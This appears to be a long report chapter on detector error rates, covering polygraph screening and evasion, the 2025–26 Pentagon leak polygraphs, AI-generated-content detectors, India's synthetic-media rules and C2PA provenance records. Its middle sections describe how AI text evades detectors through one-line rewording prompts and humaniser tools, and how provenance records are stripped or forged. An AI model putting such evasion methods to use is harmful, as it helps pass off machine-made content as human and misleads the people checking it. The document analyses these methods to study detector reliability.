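The pilot's design allows several explanations for its results. The researchers did not assign offenders at random, and the officers who reported the disclosures knew who had taken the test. Tested offenders also had an extra interview with a trained examiner, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the polygraph from that of the interview. A disclosure such as an unreported visit to a playground gives the probation service something to act on, but the researchers did not measure reoffending, so the pilot could not show how many offences such disclosures prevented.

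Parliament approved the scheme for permanent use across England and Wales, and it began in 2014. Two Acts in 2021 extended the power to terrorist offenders and, in a three-year pilot, to high-risk domestic abusers. Prosecutors cannot use a result against the offender in a criminal trial, and a failed test alone is not grounds for a return to prison. But the authorities can recall an offender who refuses the test, tries to defeat it or reveals a breach of the licence conditions. The limits on using results reduce the damage from false positives, but the law has no safeguard against false negatives, which may make a probation officer less vigilant.

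### Evasion and the prosecution of coaches

The table of 10,000 employees assumes that spies take the test unprepared. The National Research Council reviewed a series of laboratory experiments in which trained liars were substantially less likely to be caught. In one, published in 1994, about half of the trained "guilty" participants beat the test. If training worked as well for spies, the sensitive setting might catch four spies instead of eight while still failing 1,598 loyal employees.

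Most research on evading the polygraph came from one group and used mock crimes, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than measured. None of the studies examined highly motivated people with extensive training, who worry counterintelligence agencies most. The committee asked federal agencies for classified research on the question, and they produced none. Examiners say they can recognise evasion, but in most of the later experiments they recognised it poorly. Honest people who try to improve their chances of passing may instead become more likely to fail, and several agencies treat suspected evasion as a failed test.

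The federal government has tried to slow the decline in accuracy by prosecuting people who teach evasion. Chad Dixon, a coach in Indiana, received eight months in prison in 2013. Doug Williams, a former police polygraph examiner from Oklahoma, received two years in 2015. Undercover agents had posed as customers who planned to lie in government tests. Publishing general advice is lawful, so the charges concerned help given to such customers. Investigators also took the two men's customer records and circulated a list of 4,904 people to nearly 30 agencies, according to the news service McClatchy. Many of them had only bought a book and had no connection with the government.

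Prosecution may deter commercial coaches who teach people to beat the polygraph, but a foreign intelligence service can train its agents beyond the reach of American courts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two agency polygraph tests while spying.

### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

The 1988 Act exempts government, so federal agencies can use the polygraph without a specific mandate from Congress. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI tested staff to find out who was talking to journalists, and the Pentagon threatened to do the same. After news reports that the war with Iran was running down American stocks of long-range weapons, the Pentagon tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who support the country's top military commanders (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph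 Tests*). The tests took place in August, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon straps its own staff to lie detectors* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports that several dozen people, including some of the highest-ranking officers in the armed forces, took polygraph tests. Officials told the network that such tests were often routine at that level but that testing so many people was extremely rare. Two sources said that nobody failed the questions about leaking.

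With the error rates in the review's sensitive setting, about eight of 50 honest people would fail, and the chance that all 50 would pass is roughly one in 6,000. The examiners therefore probably used a lenient standard or accepted innocent explanations for suspicious reactions. At the review's lenient setting, 50 honest people would all pass about 82% of the time, but a leaker among them would also have an 80% chance of passing. The officers' clean result was thus to be expected whether or not one of them had leaked.

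O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn that polygraph results can appear more certain than they are, and calls the tests "more theater than fact". A defender could reply that the tests are still useful if they frighten people into silence or confession.

### Whether admissions justify the test

Many supporters of screening accept that the polygraph is a mediocre lie detector but argue that it is worth using because people admit things during the test, or avoid misconduct because they expect to take one. In 1983, the Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about admissions than about the test result. A panel that advised the House intelligence committee in 2000 also thought the polygraph was useful for counterintelligence, even though its results were not definitive.

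The National Research Council agreed that the test probably deterred some misconduct and prompted some admissions, but it attributed these benefits to people's belief that the machine works. It found no evidence that a real polygraph is better at drawing out admissions than a dummy that people believe is real. To show that the polygraph itself is worth having, an agency would need to compare it with a dummy, or at least with an equally long interview by an equally skilled questioner, and the British pilot made neither comparison.

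In several screening experiments, examiners could tell that a person was lying but could not reliably identify which answer was the lie. An examiner who then presses the person about the wrong question may obtain a confession to a minor lapse, decide that it explains the chart and close the matter. The agency would record a success while the serious offence went undiscovered. Agencies count admissions, but those counts cannot show how often this happens.

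The benefit might disappear if everyone knew the error rates. The committee expected evidence of inaccuracy to make the test less useful in the long run. So far the effect seems weak, since the British pilot produced many extra disclosures years after the review appeared, though few offenders on probation will have read it. Someone who knows that the test often fails innocent people might still confess to small things, to explain anything that could affect the chart, but a spy who knows how often liars pass has a strong reason to say nothing. Public knowledge of the error rates would therefore probably leave most of the minor admissions in place and remove the few that matter most, but no agency appears to have tested this.

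Defending polygraph screening as a deterrent also gives an agency a motive to keep the error rates from the public. The committee found that federal agencies did not collect their screening results in a form that anyone could use to measure accuracy. It also warned that a lenient test would lose much of its deterrent effect if it became widely known that nobody failed. If so, the news that every senior officer in the Pentagon inquiry had passed the questions about leaking may have made the test less of a deterrent to later leaks.

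## Detecting AI-generated content without a mark, 2018–2026

Unmarked detection software judges from the content alone, without a watermark or record of origin, whether AI made a picture or an essay. Like the polygraph, it can lose accuracy when people learn how to beat it, but it can also lose accuracy when nobody tries, because each new AI model leaves different traces. Universities and publishers use it by choice, and since February 2026 Indian law has in effect required large platforms to use something like it.

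### What a detector learns

Developers collect human-made and AI-made examples and train a model to tell them apart. OpenAI paired human and AI texts on the same topic to train the classifier described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), so that it would learn differences in writing rather than subject. Pangram, a commercial detector, is also trained on closely matched pairs, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The trained model gives each new item a score, and whoever runs it chooses the score above which an item counts as AI-generated.

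Many early text detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Language models favour probable words, so predictable text looks machine-made. Image and video detectors look for traces that software leaves, such as the seam where it blended a new face into a frame.

These traces come from particular generators, not from AI in general. In 2018 Siwei Lyu and colleagues at the University at Albany noticed that people in face-swapped videos hardly ever blinked, because the software had learned from photographs, which seldom show closed eyes. Within weeks of posting a draft paper, they received links to fakes that blinked. Deliberate evasion is usually unnecessary, because developers also remove some traces when they fix visible flaws to make pictures more realistic.

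Human writing also changes, which can make detectors less accurate. *Hitting a Moving Target* measured this effect by training a detector only on older human abstracts, as if language models had arrived after 2010. The detector labelled 2.3% of sentences in human-written abstracts from 2010 as AI-generated, and 15.1% of sentences in those from 2020. Retraining on recent human writing would help, but since ChatGPT's release it has become hard to be sure that recent writing is human.

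### The 2020 challenge

Facebook, Microsoft and several universities ran the first large public test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, from December 2019 to March 2020. Entrants trained their models on about 119,000 ten-second clips of paid actors, 100,000 of them fake, and could check their progress on a public test set of 4,000 more. The organisers then ranked the models on 10,000 hidden clips, half of them from the internet. Half the clips in both test sets were fake, so guessing would score 50%.

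Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model scored 82.56% on the public set, but none of the 2,114 participants reached 70% on the hidden one. The winner, with 65.18% on the hidden set, had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. A buyer who relied on the leaderboard would have chosen the wrong model and overestimated its accuracy.

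Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, scored the internet clips separately using AUC, the accuracy index that the National Research Council had applied to the polygraph. The best models reached 0.734, below the 0.81 that examiners had achieved with job applicants at Atlanta's airport. If half of the internet clips were fake, the winning model would have had to flag about 77% of the genuine clips to catch 90% of the fakes.

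Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At a rate of one in a million, a detector that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each fake it found.

### Text detectors in 2023

OpenAI released its text classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if AI had written a tenth of the essays a teacher checked, only 24% of the flagged essays would have been AI-written. The company warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

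That spring, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had tested seven widely used detectors on human-written essays (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). The detectors were almost perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, their average false positive rate was 61.22% (Liang, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). All seven flagged the same 18 of these essays as AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

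The cause was probably low perplexity, since people with a smaller English vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, false flags became much rarer. Asking it to rewrite its own college application essays in literary language cut the detection rate from up to 100% to at most 13%. Honest writers therefore risked being flagged for using plain English, while people passing off ChatGPT's work as their own could usually avoid detection by adding one instruction.

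### Fakes in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that social media users and visitors to a free checking site had found suspicious in 2024. The material included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Open-source detectors had an AUC close to 1 in their original tests, but on this material it fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Many did no better than chance. The best commercial products were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images.

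People tend to submit material they can't judge themselves, so the collection is harder than ordinary uploads, and this lowers the detectors' scores. The team also sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide whether a recording was fake, which inflates the scores of the commercial audio detectors. The comparison doesn't separate the age of the detectors from the difficulty of the material, so it can't show how much of the drop came from newer generators.

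*The Synthetic Media Shift* comes closer to isolating the effect of time. It ran unchanged detectors on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025, half of them AI-generated and half genuine photographs with misleading captions, matched by year. The specialised detectors' detection rates fell by 29 to 35 percentage points. The study also tested general-purpose AI models that can describe pictures, and the rate for one of them, Gemma 3, fell from 82% to 62%. Some of the newer images may have been better disguised, but few people who post fake pictures on X are trying to evade a particular detector.

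### How long a result holds in 2026

The best image detectors now lose much less performance on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five methods on the same data and tested them on images from 33 generators. Its own method, FOX, had an AUC of 0.961 across all 33 and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024, when the images used to select the final version of each detector became public. The other four methods scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on those 14.

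Another answer is to keep retraining detectors. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a product of their company, BitMind, which pays outsiders to compete at producing new fakes and new detectors. On generators that the earliest version was not trained on, successive versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The company ran these tests itself, but it also reported a weak result. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the product's AUC of 0.822 beat the best commercial score, yet it caught only 24% of fakes when the company set its false positive rate at 1%. A detector with a respectable AUC can therefore be nearly useless at the low false positive rate a platform would need.

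Contest organisers have become better at preventing a repeat of the 2020 surprise. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes a contest whose public test data excluded seven of its 13 video generators. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports no major change in the rankings between its public and hidden tests, which suggests that entrants had not tuned their models to the public data. Detectors of fake sound remain weak against unfamiliar generators. *ESDD 2026* (2025), the plan for a contest on fake environmental sounds, reports notably higher error rates on them.

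Text detectors have improved most. Four recent studies tested them on writing that was almost certainly human. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) drew 200 texts from a public benchmark. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013–15. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled web pages from a control period before AI text was common. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used English documents from 24 datasets. The last column applies the method PCAST used for fingerprints.

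| Human texts | Detector | Number | Wrongly flagged | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark texts | Pangram, GPTZero | 200 | 0 by either | 1 in 67 |
| Research abstracts | Pangram 3.2, GPTZero | 306 | 0 by either | 1 in 102 |
| Web pages | Pangram 4 | 20,100 | 2 | about 1 in 3,200 |
| English documents | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | about 1 in 3,200 |

The Desai study has a co-author who works for Pangram, but the web-page study reached the same bound separately. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts in the Desai study. General-purpose models have caught up with Pangram. GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did so 94% of the time. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points.

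*LLMTrace* (2025) offers a likely reason why detection accuracy has declined for images but not for text. It found newer text generators no harder to detect than older ones, probably because its detectors had trained on similar models. Vendors who retrain every few months can therefore keep up, but each published error rate applies to only one version of a detector. Accuracy is also uneven across languages. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI text in the web-page study's non-English benchmark, and an open-source detector caught 36%. Detectors can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human.

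### Edited and disguised text

The good results are for text written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Karr and colleagues also had a language model improve the wording of the human abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after this editing and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers treat such editing as a stand-in for help that many universities allow, though their instructions to the model permitted more than grammar correction. They then ran the AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewords text to evade detectors, and no more than about 4% were still flagged. They did not check whether the reworded text still made sense.

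Nobody has settled how much editing turns human writing into AI writing. The benchmarks in the Desai study count any text that has passed through a model as AI-written, even if the model changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram sets a threshold. Adding a "mixed" label does not remove the difficulty. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among application essays written before ChatGPT when it counted only "AI" labels, but the rate rose sharply for both GPTZero and Pangram when it also counted "mixed" ones. A rule that bans AI drafting but allows AI polishing requires a detector to make a distinction that may not be in its training data.

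### Whether detection must become impossible

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection gets harder as models write more like people, and they proved a limit that no detector can pass. It depends on the total variation distance between human and AI writing. The distance is 0 if both sources produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. For any detector:

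detection rate ≤ false positive rate + distance

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Its AUC can be at most 0.68, by the formula in *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024). *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that where human and AI text overlap, a better detector cannot recover information that the text does not contain.

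Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this limit applies to a single sample, and that detection is nearly always feasible with enough samples. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, and the sources differ in no other way. The distance is 0.2, and a judgement based on one text is right 60% of the time. If the judgement is based on whether most of 25 texts from the same source contain the phrase, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 texts about 98%.

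The two results are compatible. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) notes that the reply's result requires independent samples from sources that stay fixed. A platform may have hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher may have only one essay. A longer essay usually contains more evidence, but its sentences are not independent, so length alone does not guarantee an error rate near zero.

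Whether the distance will shrink towards zero remains in dispute, but so far it has not done so for unedited text. The limit implies that the distance is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so Pangram's results on the 24 datasets imply a distance of about 0.97 or more for that material, three years after the prediction. The theorem doesn't require better models to write like the average person, and developers train them to be helpful, not to be indistinguishable. Paraphrasing is a more serious threat, because people can use it to reduce the distance deliberately. The humaniser's success doesn't prove that the distance has shrunk, since the limit concerns the best possible detector, and a better one than Pangram or GPTZero might still catch the rewritten text.

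### India's duty to check declarations

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio, images and video that AI or other software has made or altered. The changes took effect on 20 February, and *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026) described free-speech objections to them the same day. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the declaration, and label synthetic content. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that a platform that fails to comply can lose its immunity from liability for users' posts.

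The rules set no error rate for the checks. Many fakes will carry no watermark or origin record, and platforms have little except detection without a mark to identify them. The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content treats that kind of detection as not yet mature. The declarations also make detection harder. Because honest users identify their own synthetic uploads, fakes are rarer among the remaining uploads, and more of their makers have something to hide.

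If users declared a million videos genuine and 1% were synthetic, BitMind's detector, at the rates the company reported for difficult videos, would flag 2,400 fakes and 9,900 genuine videos, and miss 7,600 fakes. Ordinary uploads should be easier to classify, but platforms have an incentive to flag too much, because they can lose their immunity by missing a fake, while wrongly labelling a genuine video annoys a user. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports a related worry that short deadlines will push platforms towards automated removal of satire and political commentary. A wrong label on genuine footage of police violence, for example, would also help anyone who wanted to dismiss it.

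### People wrongly accused

Most accusations rest on institutional rules, not statutes. Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, in August 2023. It had calculated that, at the advertised false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in a year. Today's best detectors would wrongly flag far fewer, but universities do not always use the best ones or keep them up to date.

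In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for doing so. The organisers cleared the writer. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early in asking a chatbot, because the newest models identify AI writing well. But a later model's accuracy does not make an earlier model's verdict reliable, and earlier studies had found chatbots worse at the task than trained detectors.

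Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's flag as weak evidence and weighing it with drafts, revision histories and the writer's explanation. This gives more protection to writers who keep their drafts. In a US federal court, anyone offering a detector's result through an expert would have to defend its reliability under Rule 702. A student facing a disciplinary panel usually has no such rule, and may not learn which version of the detector produced the score.

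## Signed records of a file's origin, 2019–2026

A detector that works without a mark has to infer a file's origin from its content. With signed metadata, the camera or AI tool attaches a record of origin when it makes the file, and a digital signature exposes later changes to the record or the content. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter launched an initiative to promote these records in November 2019. In 2021 six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the main technical standard. The public usually knows it as Content Credentials. Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon have built it into phones or cameras, and OpenAI attaches the records to its videos. Several of the new marking laws rely on standards of this kind.

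### From the camera to the viewer

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard, illustrates the process with a photograph. The camera first compiles statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the location and a thumbnail. One assertion must be a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash leaves out the space reserved for the record, since a record cannot contain a hash of itself.

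The camera then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. An organisation issues a certificate vouching that the public key belongs to the signer. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to verify websites. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which the camera embeds in the file. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds its own manifest and keeps the old one, so the file can carry its history.

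A viewer's software, or a checking website, then tests the record.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the file | Someone changed the picture after signing | The picture was misleading from the start |
| The signature matches the claim | Someone changed the record after signing | The signer's statements were false |
| The certificate was in force | The signer used an expired or revoked certificate | A thief used a certificate that nobody has reported stolen |
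| The certificate's issuer is on a trust list | The signer invented an identity | The signer is careless or dishonest |

The standard calls a record "valid" if its signature and certificate pass verification, and "trusted" if the issuer is also on a recognised list. An independent service can add a time-stamp showing that the record was signed while the certificate was in force, so the record can remain valid after its certificate expires.

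A record that passes every check proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the scene is real, because a camera will sign a staged photograph as readily as an unstaged one. C2PA (2025), in a reply to common criticisms, accepts that the records do not show whether content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft, add that a viewer's confidence should depend on how far they trust the signer. A missing record proves even less, because old photographs, pictures from most cameras and the output of many open-source AI models have never had one.

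The cryptography almost never fails, but a law that uses these records to tell AI content from genuine content needs to be judged by different error rates. The detection rate is the share of AI files whose record reaches the viewer, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine files whose record makes them look like AI. Both depend mostly on what companies and users do with files after signing.

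### Records lost on the way

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file contained a record of its origin, and posted it to eight social platforms with their default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight stripped the record. Only YouTube showed any notice, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The owners of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all sit on C2PA's steering committee.

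Platforms usually resize or compress uploads, which changes the file's data. If they kept the original record, its hash would no longer match the file, and an authentic photograph would appear to have been tampered with. Platforms can solve this by adding a new signed manifest that describes the change, but discarding the original record is easier. Users can also lose the record accidentally. The Decoder found that Sora's download button preserved it, while saving the same video through the browser's menu did not. A screenshot is a new file, so it has no record of the original either.

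Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. These audits counted labels rather than surviving records, and the two can differ. A platform may read a record and then discard it, or, as an Adobe executive told Indicator, use it internally without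 showing users anything.

According to IPTC, a standards body for news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item that came from OpenAI's models. Meta's AI tool marked its images with a simpler IPTC tag instead of Content Credentials, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images that Instagram recognised. The perfect scores for OpenAI content suggest that reliable labelling is technically feasible when the company that makes the file and the platform that receives it both support it. This strengthens the argument for a mandate, since voluntary promises had not achieved the same result elsewhere.

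Even these rates overstate how often platforms would label deceptive posts, because the testers uploaded files with their marks intact, whereas a deceiver can take a screenshot first or use a model that adds no record. A missing label is also weak evidence that a post is genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and the platform never labels a genuine one. At October's overall rate of 33%, 67 of the 967 unlabelled posts would be AI-made, or 7%, compared with 10% of all posts. At the best platform's rate in March, the figure would be about 4%.

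### Records that vouch for the wrong thing

Unlike a lost record, a false one can give the viewer confidence in a fake. On 27 August 2025 Nikon announced firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days, a photographer showed that the camera could put a genuine signature on a forged image. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the customer notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. It then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

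The false assurance continued for a time after Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that cameras with a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Checking websites also kept accepting images from cameras with revoked certificates, although C2PA's software toolkit included code that could detect them. heise online's *Photo news* reported the same problem. Revocation protects viewers only if their software checks for it, which requires an internet connection unless the record already includes the certificate's status. C2PA recommends including that status, but a camera that is offline when it signs cannot obtain it.

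Revocation also casts doubt on authentic photographs, because they share certificates with forged ones. Massachusetts courts faced a similar problem when they threw out thousands of breath tests that may have been accurate. Nikon's case still ended better, since an outsider found the fault in about a week and the company admitted it.

Records can also mislead when every statement in them is true. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, which correctly records that AI changed the picture. If a website reduces this record to an "AI" label, the photograph looks fake, which helps anyone who wants to discredit it. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. They also describe the opposite deception, in which someone signs an AI image with a stolen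 certificate and declares that a camera took it. A checker would accept the image until somebody reported the theft and the trust list was updated.

The reliability of a record depends heavily on where the file is signed. An AI company can sign files in a data centre that it controls, but a personal computer's owner can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the record. Phones protect their signing software better, and some expensive cameras have secure chips, but Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot give high-confidence results. The standard was originally meant for pictures such as news photographs and footage of police violence, which come from such devices. Records are therefore less reliable for the genuine pictures that most need them than for AI companies' own output.

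### Finding a lost record again

To make lost records recoverable under C2PA's approach, the company that signs a file stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides a watermark in the picture with an identifier that leads to it. The watermark may survive compression that removes the metadata, although a determined person may be able to remove the watermark too. If there is no watermark, the checker can compute a fingerprint, a summary of the content that stays similar after small changes, and search the repository for a match. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

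To assess how much this layering helps, Young and colleagues considered files that an online service had signed, watermarked and fingerprinted, and listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might see after attacks and errors. Only 20 gave a high-confidence answer. In all 20, either the file still contained a manifest that passed the checks, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. These are counts of possible cases, so they do not mean that a third of real files would get a reliable answer. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield nothing until more companies adopt the standard.

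If a platform has only stripped a picture's metadata, the hash may still match, in which case the recovered record is as good as the original. Compressing the picture, however, changes the hash. The watermark can still find the record, but nobody can be confident that the picture is the one the company signed. Young and colleagues recommend leaving such results to investigators and showing the public only the high-confidence ones. Under that advice, watermarks would restore few of the labels that social media platforms now lose, unless the platforms also signed their compressed copies.

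C2PA launched a conformance programme in 2025 to address false assurance. Makers of signing and checking tools, and the organisations that issue certificates, submit evidence that they follow the standard and sign a legal agreement. C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. Each signing certificate also records a security level, so a checker could treat a signature from a data centre differently from one made on a laptop. Platforms have no agreed way to show viewers the difference, and each may choose its own.

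Critics doubt that this is enough for serious uses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that the standard may mislead users and policymakers who rely on it prematurely, and advises against using it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA distinguishes flaws in its specification from mistakes by the companies that implement it, but either can lead a viewer to trust a forged photograph. As of September 2025, C2PA had not requested an independent review, though it pointed to two public ones, from the US standards institute NIST and from the National Security Agency with partner agencies. A conformance test can show that a product follows the rules, but measuring error rates would require tracking marked files through ordinary use, as the journalists did.

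### How labels change belief

Labels seem to have some effect on viewers who see them. The Washington Post reported that Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found AI labels effective at telling people that content was fake. But viewers take a label to mean more than it does. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" reduced belief in both true and false headlines, whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

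In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested provenance records with 595 people in the US and UK. The records often made people doubt deceptive images, especially when they showed that an image combined several pictures. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest images, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the content. Ordinary handling can break a record, so this error could affect many genuine photographs.

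It is less clear whether unlabelled content gains unearned trust. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. Young and colleagues expect the opposite in the long run, with viewers growing suspicious of anything without a record. Both could happen, since most people may hardly notice a missing label while labels are rare but may see it as evidence of deceit once they are common. Suspicion would most affect people who film abuses with cheap phones or without an internet connection, and it would help officials who want to dismiss their footage. Young and colleagues left the question to later user studies, so legislators who require labels now are acting before anyone knows which reaction will dominate.

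### Privacy and control of the trust list

A signed record can help a court establish where a video came from, but it can also help a government find the person who filmed it. The standard's example of a photograph includes its GPS location. C2PA replies that using the standard is optional and that people can control what a record contains. Editing software can later remove some assertions, but it must declare the removal. Certificates are still a problem because the system works by identifying signers. Microsoft has released a prototype that would let people sign under a pseudonym or with stronger anonymity. This protects the photographer but gives the viewer less information about whom to trust. The repositories are another risk because their operators hold copies of the records and set their own privacy policies.

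Another objection concerns who controls the trust list. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have seats on the committee that governs C2PA, so companies that make AI generators help decide whose signatures count as trusted. If an independent photographer's certificate comes from an unlisted issuer, checking tools may not treat the photographer's record as trusted even when it is valid. C2PA replies that any issuer can join if it meets published requirements, and that websites have relied on similar lists for decades. Under the standard, checking tools should also let users add signers of their choice.

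That last safeguard helps a newsroom that knows its photographers, but it does little for a photographer trying to reach the public, because most people will never change the default list. Whoever controls the list would gain power if a law required platforms to display only trusted records, since exclusion would then affect what everyone sees. Without a list, though, anyone could create a certificate in the name of a news agency, so the practical remedy is to give excluded signers a way to appeal.

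## Message scanning, age checks and drunk-driver sensors, 2021–2026

Software that scans messages for child abuse images, estimates someone's age or looks for drunk drivers has to infer the answer from a picture, a face or a breath, so it will sometimes be wrong. Since 2021, lawmakers in Britain, the European Union, Australia and the United States have written rules for such detectors, but none has set a maximum error rate.

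| Law | Accuracy required | Who produces the evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK orders to scan messages | Minimum standards approved by a minister | Tool developers, with the regulator grading it | No accredited tool announced |
| EU permission to scan messages | Errors as low as possible | Companies, in yearly reports | Renewed until 2028 |
| UK age checks | "Highly effective" | Websites and their suppliers | In force since 2025 |
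| US car sensors | "Accurately" | NHTSA | Rule two years overdue |

### Matching known images and judging new ones

Companies search for child abuse images in two ways. Hash matching computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. Companies also use classifiers, which are AI models trained on examples, to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. They use other classifiers to search conversations for signs of grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes.

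In its 2022 impact assessment for a proposed law, the European Commission put the false positive rate of PhotoDNA, the best-known hash-matching tool, at no more than one in 50 billion. It also cited figures from two developers. Thorn, an American non-profit, had reported that its image classifier could find 80% of the abuse images in a test set while 99.9% of its flags were correct. Microsoft had reported that reviewers cleared 12 of every 100 conversations that its grooming tool flagged.

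The Thorn and Microsoft figures are predictive values, so they hold only for the mix of material the developers examined. If half the pictures in Thorn's test showed abuse, the classifier's false positive rate would be about 0.08%. Among ten million private pictures, 100 of them abusive, it would flag 80 of the abusive ones and about 8,000 innocent ones, so only 1% of its flags would be correct. At PhotoDNA's rate, the same ten million pictures would almost certainly produce no false match.

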